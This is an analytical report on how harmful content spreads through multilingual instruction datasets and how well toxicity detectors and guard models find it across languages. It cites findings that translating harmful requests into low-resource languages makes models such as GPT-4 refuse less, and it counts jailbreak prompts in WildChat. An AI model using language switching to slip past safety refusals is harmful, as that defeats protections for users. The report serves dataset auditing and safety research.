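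The Wi-Fi request goes into every prompt. The "deeper" and "more concrete" versions could be worse than the seed, since they ask for more detail. GPT-4 might soften or decline some of them. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a study of how models paraphrase sensitive text, cites OpenAI's figures for a standard test, on which GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.48%. That test uses English prompts and measures toxicity, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 would soften or decline a polite request in Zulu for break-in instructions.

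If GPT-4 refuses the rewritten request, the result is a useful example of a refusal, but if it complies, the new pair may be more harmful than the seed. Whether it refuses seems to depend heavily on language. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 complied more often when researchers translated harmful requests into low-resource languages. It also cites a study of 23 languages and three model families in which refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9% as language resources decreased. These tests used deliberately harmful requests, so M2Lingual's refusal rate could be quite different. Toxic wording seems to follow a similar pattern. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, in which toxicity tended to rise as a language's resources fell.

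Added turns can put further pressure on the model. The instructions require follow-up messages that make sense whatever the model answered before. One kind of follow-up must tell the model that its answer "was not good enough". If GPT-4 had just refused to help with the Wi-Fi, that message would press it to try again, and its next reply would teach a model trained on the data either to keep refusing or to give in. A change of topic would instead ease the pressure and surround the harmful request with harmless turns.

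### Did anyone screen the seeds?

Maheshwary and colleagues list the Aya Dataset's lack of harm flags as a limitation of their work and repeat its makers' view that the risk is low. To reduce that risk, they ran OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic harm classifier, on the generated pairs and removed those it flagged, which were less than 0.2% of the total. They do not describe screening the seeds before expanding them.

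It is unclear whether Maheshwary and colleagues checked the copied seeds afterwards. In one passage they apply the flag rate to "M2Lingual", which includes the seeds, and in another only to the generated pairs. In either case, the check came after the rewriting, so if the classifier flagged one of a seed's six rewrites, deleting that rewrite would leave the other five, along with the seed and any conversations. The dataset stores the seed's request with each item, so someone could find the related items, but the researchers mention removing only the flagged text.

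Their counts also disagree with one another, and with the *M2Lingual* card on Hugging Face:

| Quantity | In the paper | On the card | Rows in the released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 175,000 or 182,000 | 182,000 | 173,672 |
| Seeds | 14,140 or 15,100 | 14,140 | 13,686 |
| Rewrites | 106,260 planned | 94,948 | 88,737, by subtraction |
| Conversations | 75,000 | 71,395 | 71,249, by subtraction |
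| Untouched Aya pairs used in the comparison test | 86,000 or 94,900 | Not given | Not included |

The release contains fewer rewrites than planned partly because the team also filtered out pairs with long repetitions. There may be fewer seeds than planned because the card lists Kurdish, for which the Aya Dataset has only 79 pairs, too few to draw the planned 100. These differences are mostly around a tenth and don't change the explanation of how harm spreads, but they make any count of harmful descendants approximate.

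### Instructions written backwards

Köksal and colleagues reversed the usual order by starting with a document in, say, Yoruba and translating it into English. A language model then wrote an instruction that the English text would answer, and a translation program turned that instruction into Yoruba. Each finished pair consists of the translated instruction and the original document, so the answer doesn't have the awkwardness of translated text. The method produced 1,718,449 pairs in 194 languages.

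The process also keeps any harmful text in the document word for word. Advice to burn charcoal indoors, which was one person's opinion on a web page, becomes the model answer to "How can I stay warm in a power cut?"

Köksal and colleagues noticed violent content in their web material, so they ran a hate-speech classifier on the English version of each pair and discarded unsuitable ones. This helps, but a hate-speech classifier isn't designed to catch dangerous advice that is politely worded. It also checks the translation, while the model is trained on the original. If the translator softens a Yoruba slur, the classifier may pass the pair and leave the slur in the data. The risk is probably greatest in the languages with the fewest resources. The team's translations from these languages into English scored 45.5 on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with more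 than 60 for well-resourced languages.

About a third of the sampled documents never became pairs (36% for web text and 34% for Wikipedia). These losses include duplicates and instructions in the wrong language, so they don't measure how much hate speech there was.

### Counting the descendants

Suppose a pool has N seeds, of which a share p is harmful. Each seed has a fan-out of k, and harm survives in a given descendant with probability t. The expected number of harmful descendants is

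N · p · t · k.

The total number of descendants is N · k, so the harmful share is

(N · p · t · k) / (N · k) = p · t.

When every seed produces the same number of new examples, k, doubling k doubles the number of harmful examples but leaves their share unchanged. Since t can't exceed 1, inheritance alone can't raise that share above p in this case.

Introduced harm needs another term. If a step adds harm to a harmless seed's descendant with probability a, the share becomes

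p · t + (1 − p) · a.

When p is small, a can easily account for most of the harmful descendants. If p is 0.1%, t is 1 and a is 1%, roughly ten in eleven harmful descendants would come from harmless seeds, and even a perfect audit of the seeds would miss them.

If ten of the 7,000 Aya Dataset seeds used for M2Lingual were harmful, p would be 0.14%. Ten is an invented figure, because nobody knows the real number. If the harm is in the requests and always survives rewriting, the six planned rewrites per seed would produce 60 harmful requests among 42,000, which is again 0.14%. If it survives half the time, they would produce 30, or 0.07%. The dataset card's counts work out at about 5.4 rewrites and 5.3 conversations per seed, so the ten seeds would have around 107 descendants. Including the copied seeds, that makes 117 harmful rows if all the harm survives, or about 63 if half does. If the harm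 is only in the answers, and GPT-4 answers well, only the ten copied seeds would be harmful.

Bactrian-X translates about 67,000 English seeds into 51 other languages, so one harmful request among the seeds becomes 52 rows in a dataset of 3.4 million pairs. Its share of the data stays at 0.0015%, but it is harder to remove after translation, when someone has to find 52 rows in 52 languages instead of one row that an English speaker can read. A harmful answer would spread in the same way only if the builders translated the answers too, rather than having a model write new ones.

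Toxic translation errors could far outnumber those 52 rows. If translation added toxicity to 0.1% of the requests, a low rate compared with those in the HolisticBias test, it would produce about 3,400 toxic requests. Bactrian-X used a different translator and different text from that test, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

### When the share does change

The share stays near p · t only if harmful and harmless seeds have the same average fan-out. Otherwise it is

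p · t · (k_H / k̄),

where k_H is the average fan-out of the harmful seeds and k̄ is the average for all seeds. M2Lingual planned six rewrites for each Aya Dataset seed and nine for each Aya Collection seed, an average of 7.5. Ten harmful seeds make up 0.071% of all 14,140. If all ten came from the Aya Dataset and their harm always survived, they would account for 0.056% of the rewrites. If they came from the Aya Collection, they would account for 0.085%. A filter that discards refusals would lower k_H, while a builder who favours long or unusual seeds might raise it by accident.

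Sampling can change the share of harmful pairs before expansion starts. Suppose one language has 10,000 pairs, of which 10 are harmful, and another has 100 pairs, of which 5 are harmful. Together, 0.15% of the pairs are harmful. A builder who takes 100 pairs from each language can expect about 5.1 harmful pairs among 200, or 2.6%, about 17 times the original share. Sampling equally lowers the share if the smaller language is the cleaner one.

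M2Lingual's seeds from the Aya Dataset follow this equal-sampling plan, which represents small languages more fairly but gives a few people a great deal of influence. If M2Lingual includes all 12 languages with five or fewer contributors each, at most 60 people supplied about 17% of those 7,000 seeds. The plan also called for 600 rewrites of requests written by Zulu's only contributor, the same number as for English, which had dozens of volunteers.

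## How well do automatic detectors find harm outside English?

Most figures for harmful text in multilingual data come from automatic detectors. They are fairly good at finding explicit insults, threats and sexual text in widely spoken languages. They often miss polite or culturally specific harm, and they flag some harmless text that mentions a minority. Two detectors can flag largely different items in the same data. Most published tests use social media comments or chatbot answers, so their results may not hold for seed examples.

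### Four kinds of detector

The simplest automatic detector is a word list. Costa-jussà's team checked translations with Toxicity-200, the NLLB project's list, which covers about 200 languages. Word lists flag any listed word regardless of context, so a dictionary entry for a swear word gets the same flag as an insult.

A classifier learns from text that people have labelled and returns a score, usually from 0 to 1. The user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as toxic. Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, all work this way. A Perspective score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object to the text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike ordinary datasets. The paper also reports that Perspective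 scores only the first 501 characters. Chatbot answers are often several times longer, so a dangerous final paragraph could go unscored.

Guard models such as Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Granite Guardian can judge a request, an answer or both. Qwen3Guard gives each answer a safety label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a separate label for refusal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy that the user supplies, so two users with different policies can get different verdicts on the same text.

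Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to label the text. In one test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to reply with only "toxic" or "not toxic".

Coverage varies widely between detectors. The figures below for Detoxify and Perspective come from Hartmann and colleagues, and the figure for PolyGuard comes from *BanglaShield* (2026), which describes a guard for Bangla.

| Detector | Kind | Languages |
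|---|---|---|
| Toxicity-200 | Word list | About 200 |
| Perspective API | Classifier | 18 |
| PolyGuard | Guard model | 17 |
| Detoxify | Classifier | 7 (English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish) |

Perspective supports 18 languages, so it leaves at least 47 of the Aya Dataset's 65 languages uncovered. A long list of supported languages can also mislead. *Translate, then Detect* lists a classifier that supports 102 languages. It extends a model trained on text in many languages, but its toxicity examples came from Jigsaw's data, which may have included no labelled insults in most of the 102.

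### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it does not flag. Measuring either requires trusted judgements of which items are harmful, usually made by people.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, publish counts that allow both to be worked out for Qwen3Guard in Korean. They gave harmful requests to Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, before and after training it further on harmless instructions. A native Korean speaker then marked the answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. For 150 answers from the retrained model, the results were:

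| | Guard flagged | Guard passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader marked unsafe | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Reader marked safe | 17 | 94 | 111 |

The guard flagged 36 of the 39 answers that the reader marked unsafe (92% sensitivity) and passed 94 of the 111 marked safe (85% specificity). On the original model's answers to the same requests, it flagged only 6 of the 12 marked unsafe (50% sensitivity), but its specificity was 96%. Both tests used the same guard, language and reader, and differed only in the style and content of the answers.

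The results also depend on who reads the answers. A second native speaker marked 26 of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with the first reader's 12, and the guard had flagged 9 of those 26, or 35%. The sample also included every request on which the guard's verdict had changed between the two versions, but only some of the others, so it contained too few answers that the guard had passed. The true sensitivity is therefore probably lower than these figures, and the true specificity higher.

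Specificity matters most when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 seeds are harmful. A detector with 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity would flag 92 of them, along with nearly 1,500 harmless seeds. Even at 99% specificity, about half the flags would be false alarms. The share of seeds flagged can therefore be far from the share that are harmful, although an auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them.

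### Two detectors on the same conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service on more than 2.5 million turns of conversation:

| | Detoxify | OpenAI | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot's turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Detoxify and OpenAI's detector agreed on only about a third of the user turns that at least one of them had flagged. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector was missing many toxic turns. If every flag had been correct and the two detectors had together found all the toxic user turns, Detoxify would have caught 78% of them and OpenAI's detector 58%. Any toxic turns that both missed would lower these figures.

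Language may explain part of the gap. Only 53% of the turns were in English, and 13% were in Chinese, which Detoxify does not cover. Zhao and colleagues don't break down the agreement by language, so their results don't show whether it does. They also set Detoxify's threshold low, at 0.1, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer flags and changed the overlap.

The WildChat comparison mostly covers sexual content, which made up 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's service flagged. A seed pool of recipes, health questions and proverbs could contain quite different harm, so the WildChat figures are a poor guide to how well either detector would find it.

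### Four guard models in four languages

Nikkumbh and colleagues also labelled 120 of Tiny Aya's answers, 30 each in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, without seeing Qwen3Guard's classifications. They then counted how often four guard models agreed with their labels. They were unsure about three Swahili answers, which leaves 27 in that language.

| Guard model | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
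|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 80% or more | 24 of 30 | 80% or more | Below 80% |
| PolyGuard | 11 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 17 of 27 |
| Granite Guardian | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 27 |

The team had set 80% as the minimum for trusting a guard in a language. In Korean, Qwen3Guard only just reached that minimum and the other guards fell short. Cohen's kappa between Qwen3Guard and the labels was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili, the language with the fewest resources.

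The ranking is less certain than it may look in the table. With 30 answers, an observed agreement of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. No one on the team reads Swahili, so the Swahili labels are based on English translations. PolyGuard did worst in English, which a lack of language skill is unlikely to explain. Its standard for what counts as unsafe may have differed from the labellers'.

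All 120 items were a model's answers to deliberately harmful requests. Seeds are mostly harmless, and people wrote many of them, so these percentages can't be applied to a seed pool. The team did not test whether the guards could find a rare dangerous answer among thousands of ordinary ones.

A separate check offers limited evidence about false alarms. Nikkumbh and colleagues had the original Tiny Aya answer about 250 harmless requests in each language, worded to look slightly alarming. Qwen3Guard flagged 1.6% of the answers in English, 4.8% in Chinese, 5.6% in Korean and 10.4% in Swahili. Nobody read these answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. Still, an auditor who took such rates at face value could conclude that Swahili data was six times as harmful as English data, even if much of the difference came from the guard.

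### Word lists and prompted models in 28 languages

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of languages, with a test set in 28. For each language, native speakers adapted about 1,000 English prompts from Reddit and added 50 to 100 that were offensive in their own culture but contained no swear words. For example, criticism of the monarchy is a serious matter in Thailand, so even a plain question about a monarch's role can lead to an answer that offends some Thai readers.

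Toxicity-200 flagged 24% of the prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. It flagged almost none of the harmless sentence endings that the translators had written, so its specificity on those was close to 100%. The 24% isn't quite a sensitivity, because De Wynter and colleagues chose about half of the English prompts for having led to toxic continuations, and those prompts had low toxicity scores themselves. But the list's flag rate was lower still on the culturally specific prompts, by about eight percentage points on average.

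The researchers also asked ten language models from 2023 and 2024 to score each prompt for eight kinds of harm. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They were much worse at microaggressions (small slights against a group), bias and attacks on identity.

The ranking of detectors depended on how agreement with human labels was measured. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, matched the exact human label more often than any other model but came close to last on weighted Cohen's kappa. When most items have the same label, a detector can get many exact matches by giving nearly every item that label. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, though it was still well below human agreement. Newer models may do better on subtle harm, but high percentage agreement alone wouldn't show it.

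### Does it help to translate into English first?

English has the most labelled data, so an obvious approach is to translate everything into English and use an English detector. *Translate, then Detect* tested this on human-labelled comments in 17 languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

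The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best classifier of untranslated text in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had been trained on a different kind of text. It won in only three of seven languages where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, but most seed pools have no such classifier.

The comparison somewhat favours translation, because there were more translated combinations to choose the best from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used one fixed classifier. The benefit grew with translation quality and with the amount of text available in the language. Translation therefore helps least in languages with little text, where direct detectors also tend to be weakest.

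The study also compared an English classifier with Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge. After translation, the classifier was more accurate in six of the seven lowest-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so this result may not apply to the best current models.

Translating answers into English can considerably change the share that a detector flags. Qwen3Guard flagged 6.2% of the original Tiny Aya's Swahili answers to harmful requests. When Nikkumbh and colleagues translated the unflagged answers into English and ran Qwen3Guard on them, the total share flagged rose to 17.9%. Some of the extra flags may be correct detections of harm that Qwen3Guard missed in Swahili, and others may result from translation errors. Nobody checked the translations, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the true rate of harmful answers.

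### Guards for African and South Asian languages

Several groups have built guards or tests for languages that the general tools cover badly. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate guard for each of ten South Asian languages and for English. Their accuracy on requests was 86.4% in English and 83.6% to 85.1% in the other languages. Their accuracy on answers was 84.9% in English and 81.2% to 84.1% in the others.

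These gaps of a few points are much smaller than the differences in the four-guard comparison. They suggest that a guard can work nearly as well in Tamil or Urdu as in English if it is trained on data in that language. But each guard was tested on items from the project's own dataset, which probably resembled its training data, so accuracy could be lower on a pool from another source. An error rate of around 15% would also produce many false alarms in a mostly harmless pool.

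*AfriGuard* (2026) runs existing guards, including PolyGuard, WildGuard and Llama Guard, on text in ten African languages and on its English translation. If a guard misses a dangerous request in Hausa but catches the translation, for example, the language is probably the problem, whereas if it misses both, the problem is more likely to be the subject or the guard's definition of harm.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) addresses cultural knowledge in South-East Asia, with 870,000 synthetic training examples per language. Synthetic data makes this scale affordable, but a guard model trained on it may miss the same harms as the model that generated it.

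### What detectors tend to get wrong

The most worrying gap for seed pools is in detecting politely worded harm. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. Friendly advice to burn charcoal indoors would probably not meet that definition. Guard models cover a wider range of harm and should do better, but the tests above don't measure how well they find bad advice in answers to innocent questions.

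Detectors can miss local slurs even in languages they officially support. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Bias can also inflate scores. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective gives German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. A dataset builder who used the same threshold for Hindi and German would probably remove too little Hindi text and too much German text.

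Mixed-language and transliterated text is another weak point for detectors. People often write Bangla in Latin letters or combine it with English in one sentence. Many models split words into familiar fragments, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* notes works badly with unusual spellings and mixed scripts. Newer versions of Perspective process individual characters for that reason. *BanglaShield* notes that earlier research on guards compared languages rather than the written forms of one language. Expanding a seed dataset can itself create this problem, since a detector might catch a harmful M2Lingual seed but miss its transliterated or dialect versions.

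Detectors can flag harmless mentions of identity as toxic. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that detectors too often flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Detoxify's documentation warns of similar bias against vulnerable minorities. Detectors could plausibly make the same mistake with sentences that name a religion. If a dataset builder deletes everything that scores above a threshold, the model may be trained on fewer ordinary examples about these groups.

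Prompted language models also make errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven models with crowd labels on English news comments, and all seven flagged too many comments that addressed someone as "you". Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

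Instructions and answers address the reader constantly, so this bias could have been a serious problem for seed pools. But Haiku did not show it on a set of dialogues between people and chatbots, which resemble seed data more closely. The results are for English, so they can't show what happens in the many languages that omit the pronoun or have several words for "you". A modest overall agreement score would not reveal such a bias either, because it combines comments of every kind.

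### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will end its Perspective service after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun the text to check the scores in those papers, or score a new translation of an old dataset for comparison.

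Repeating a measurement was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without offering numbered versions that users could select. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of English prompts, with a later version of the model. Although the text was identical, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The same study rescored the answers of 37 language models in a public benchmark, and their ranking changed.

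If a team had scored a seed pool with the earlier version and the data expanded from that pool with the later one, it could have concluded that expansion removed half the toxicity.

The replacements for Perspective solve only part of this problem. Detoxify's weights are public, so researchers can keep a copy and reproduce its scores years later, but it covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18. It was also trained on Jigsaw's data, and its definition of toxicity is much like Perspective's. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so its results, like Perspective's, can change without notice. Guard models with public weights can give repeatable results if researchers record the exact version and the policy text, but Hartmann and colleagues say they seldom do so carefully enough.

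Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users must get each original dataset separately. They can then run a new detector on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. For a pool outside those 77 datasets, a builder has until the end of the month to record Perspective scores, along with the date and threshold.

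## How much harmful material has been found, and in which languages?

In published results, OpenAI's moderation service flagged well under 1% of the text in every purpose-built instruction dataset, and between about 3% and 6% in three large collections of people's chats with AI models. The one published figure for Aya has no traceable source. The researchers did not split any of these rates by language, so the rates can't be used to work out how much harmful text is in the Swahili seeds, for example.

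### Flag rates by dataset

The rates below come from three papers. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other datasets, including ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share online) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related demo site). Maheshwary and colleagues published the figures for Aya and M2Lingual. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. A turn is one request and its answer.

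| Dataset | Detector | Unit and sample | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | OpenAI | Turns, 52,002 pairs | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | OpenAI | Turns, 15,011 pairs | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| OpenAssistant | OpenAI | Turns, 46,283 conversations | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | OpenAI | Turns, 94,145 conversations | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI | Turns, random sample of 1,000 examples | 3.08% | 4.12% |
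| WildChat | OpenAI | Turns, about 2.6 million | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| WildChat | Detoxify | Turns, about 2.6 million | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Aya | Not stated, presumably OpenAI | Not stated | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| M2Lingual, before removals | OpenAI | Single messages, number not stated | 0.21% | 0.13% |
| ShareChat | OpenAI | Turns, 660,293 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| ShareChat | Detoxify | Turns in languages Detoxify supports | 4.1% | 1.6% |

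How people produced the text probably explains much of the variation in these rates. The service flagged none of the requests that Databricks employees wrote for Dolly, but it flagged about one in 17 requests in WildChat, which came from a free chatbot that anyone could use without an account. Pools without harm labels don't necessarily contain more harmful material. OpenAssistant is the only seed pool in the table that people labelled for harm, and its rates are higher than those of Aya, Dolly or Alpaca.

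OpenAssistant's figures may include some messages more than once. Zhao and colleagues list 46,283 conversations averaging 2.34 turns, which comes to about 217,000 messages if each turn is a request and a reply, but the dataset contains only 161,443. They probably followed each branch of a conversation from the opening request to the end, so they would have counted an opening request with five replies at least five times. One offensive opening request with many replies could therefore raise the rate noticeably.

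The LMSYS-Chat-1M figures come from a sample of only 1,000 examples. A rate of 3.08% can't be a share of exactly 1,000 turns, so the examples were presumably whole conversations, with around 2,000 turns in total. About 62 flagged requests would give the published rate. If the turns were independent, the rate for the full dataset could plausibly be between 2.3% and 3.8%. The true uncertainty is larger, because turns in the same conversation tend to be alike.

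The share of data flagged can vary greatly depending on whether turns or whole conversations are counted. In ShareChat, the service flagged 2.9% of requests and 3.2% of answers, but 9.4% of conversations contained at least one flagged turn. It flagged a request in 6.8% of conversations and an answer in 5.8%, so it must have flagged both in roughly 3.2%. A builder who discards every conversation with a flagged turn would lose about three times as much of the data as the turn-level rates suggest.

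In April and May 2023, WildChat's answers were toxic more often than its requests. The share of toxic answers then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. The 5.18% in the table is a full-year average, so a builder who used only seeds from later months would probably find a lower share. Some of the harmful requests are duplicates. The most common jailbreak in WildChat appears 3,903 times, from 211 users, and at least one of the two detectors flagged 62% of the answers to it.

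Yan and colleagues suggest that ShareChat has lower rates than WildChat because people share conversations they consider appropriate. But ShareGPT's users also chose what to share, and the service flagged only 0.16% of their requests. The two collections cover different chatbots, languages and years, and OpenAI may have changed the service between the measurements. It isn't clear how much of either gap reflects the conversations themselves.

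### Where does the Aya figure come from?

The source of the Aya row in Maheshwary and colleagues' table is unknown. They write in the caption that the table's figures are "reported from respective dataset papers", and their rows for Alpaca, OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and WildChat match Zhao and colleagues' exactly. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure Aya, and Singh and colleagues discuss toxic speech in the Aya Dataset without giving a rate. The row and caption already appear in Maheshwary and colleagues' 2024 preprint, with no further source. They may have run the moderation service on Aya themselves and written an incomplete caption.

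It is also unclear whether "Aya" refers to the 204,114 pairs of the Aya Dataset, a portion of the much larger Aya Collection, or a mixture of the two.

Maheshwary and colleagues also give an average of 0.22% for Aya, but the mean of the row's two figures, 0.10% and 0.24%, is 0.17%. In every other row, the stated average is the mean of the two figures, apart from rounding. Weighting by the average lengths they report for Aya's requests and answers doesn't explain the difference, since it gives about 0.20%.

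A typing error in one digit would explain why the reported average of 0.22% doesn't match the rates for requests and answers. The average would be correct if the rate for requests were 0.20% or the rate for answers were 0.34%. The average itself could also be wrong, perhaps copied from the ShareGPT row, where 0.22% is correct.

If the two rates are right and describe the whole Aya Dataset, the service would have flagged about 200 requests and 490 answers. If all 490 answers were toxic, each one's independent chance of prompting a report would have to be below about 0.6% for there to be at least a 5% chance of no reports. If only half were toxic, it would have to be below about 1.2%. In either case, the absence of reports that reassured Singh and colleagues would show mainly that volunteers rarely reported toxic text.

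The English datasets offer some evidence that most of the flags on Aya are correct. The service flagged none of Dolly's requests and at most 0.02% of Alpaca's requests or answers. Every false alarm counts as a flag, so the service must raise very few false alarms on ordinary English instructions. Applying this to Aya assumes that the service behaves the same way in other languages.

But only about 2% of the Aya Dataset is in English, and nobody has published such a check for the rest. OpenAI's service could raise more false alarms in some languages, as Qwen3Guard may do in Swahili.

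### Did rewriting make requests worse and answers safer?

The service flagged M2Lingual's requests more often than Aya's (0.21% against 0.10%), but M2Lingual's answers less often (0.13% against 0.24%). This could mean that GPT-4 kept or added harmful content when it rewrote requests, but replaced some of the volunteers' harmful answers with safer ones.

Text lengths offer slight support. M2Lingual's answers are about 25% longer than Aya's, so they contain more text that could trigger a flag, yet the service flagged fewer of them. But M2Lingual's requests are also about 27% longer, which might explain part of the rise in their flag rate.

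Testing this reading would require comparing the rewrites with their seeds, but Maheshwary and colleagues don't report a rate for the 14,140 seeds. If the service flagged 0.30% of the seed requests, the rate fell to 0.21% after expansion, but if it flagged only 0.05%, the rate roughly quadrupled.

The Aya row is a poor substitute because sampling equally from each language could have changed the rate before GPT-4 rewrote anything. For example, Kurdish pairs make up 0.04% of the Aya Dataset, but if all of them became seeds, they would make up about 1.1% of the seeds planned from that dataset, nearly thirty times their original share.

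About three in five of the planned rewrites come from the Aya Collection, whose tasks include explaining jokes and summarising articles, rather than from the hand-written Aya Dataset. Each M2Lingual conversation also has at least one follow-up request. GPT-4 wrote these as new messages, so they can't be compared with a single seed request.

Chance could also explain the differences if the Aya sample was small. The smallest number of pairs that could produce both 0.10% and 0.24% after rounding is 2,041, with two flagged requests and five flagged answers. With so few flags, the true rates could easily be the same as M2Lingual's. Chance is an unlikely explanation if Maheshwary and colleagues tested all 204,114 pairs, but they don't report how many they tested. If the 0.10% is a typing error and the service flagged 0.20% of Aya's requests, there is almost no rise to explain.

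Another detector might give different results. On ShareChat, Detoxify flagged requests far more often than answers, while OpenAI's service flagged answers slightly more often. Yan and colleagues think the two tools probably differ in how they score users' and assistants' writing styles. A detector whose scores depend on writing style could rate volunteers' answers as more harmful than GPT-4's even when they are equally safe.

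The summary figure for M2Lingual, less than 0.2%, is true of the average (0.17%) but not of the requests (0.21%). The share of pairs with a flag on the request, the response or both would be at least 0.21%, and as much as 0.34% if no pair had both flagged.

### What did screening remove from Bactrian-X?

Maheshwary and colleagues note that the Bactrian-X paper has no toxicity analysis. Nikkumbh and colleagues provide a little evidence about the dataset. They wanted harmless training data for their experiments on Tiny Aya, so they took English, Korean and Chinese instructions from Bactrian-X, cleaned them with another tool and screened them with Qwen3Guard. This screening removed 26 "flagged or refusing items", and the final set had 600 instructions in each language, or 1,800 rows.

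They do not state how many items they screened, so the removal rate is unknown, but it has an upper limit. If each item was one row, they must have screened at least 1,826 rows, and the guard removed at most 1.4% of them. If each item was an instruction in all three languages, they must have screened at least 626 items, and the guard removed at most 4.2%. They also had at least 548 spare rows that had passed the screening. If those rows belonged to the same batch, the limit for single rows falls to 1.1%.

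None of these limits is an estimate of harm. The 26 items include refusals, which are often harmless and may be useful for training. Nikkumbh and colleagues don't report how many items the guard removed for each reason or in each language. Some of the flags were probably wrong. If Qwen3Guard flagged these rows as often as it flagged Tiny Aya's answers to harmless requests, 600 rows in each language would produce about 72 flags, far more than 26. Those requests were worded to look alarming, so ordinary Bactrian-X rows should trigger fewer flags. But all 26 removals could be refusals or false alarms.

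Rows in which no harm was found could still be of poor quality. When the team checked the quality of 30 Korean rows, seven failed, more than the three allowed.

In another experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained on 519 pairs from the Aya Dataset, 173 in each of the same three languages. They do not report a flag rate for these pairs, which would have been one of the few measurements of Aya pairs with a known sample and detector.

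### What do the overall rates allow in each language?

None of the papers that report these figures gives a flag rate by language for Aya, Bactrian-X or OpenAssistant, and none gives any rate for xP3. Someone may have measured these rates elsewhere, but readers can infer very little about individual languages from the overall rates.

The overall flag rate is an average of the rates in each language, weighted by how much text each language contributes. If a language makes up a share w of the text, and the overall rate is r, the rate in that language can be no higher than

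r / w.

Zhao and colleagues give the share of OpenAssistant's turns in each of its main languages. Combined with the 0.53% rate for requests, these shares set the following limits:

| Language | Share of turns | Highest possible flag rate for requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.02% | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 17.56% | 3.0% |
| Russian | 10.25% | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 4.08% | 13.0% |
| German | 3.87% | 13.7% |
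| French | 3.28% | 16.2% |
| All others together | 4.94% | 10.7% |

The true rates are probably far below most of these limits, since a language could reach its limit only if everything the service flagged was in that language. But the table shows that a small language could have a high rate even when the overall rate is low. A single language among the "others" could have a rate well above 10.7%.

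The problem is worse for the Aya Dataset, where the overall flagged rate of 0.24% is compatible with any rate in Kurdish from 0% to 100%. Even if the service had flagged every Kurdish answer, this would have added less than 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate.

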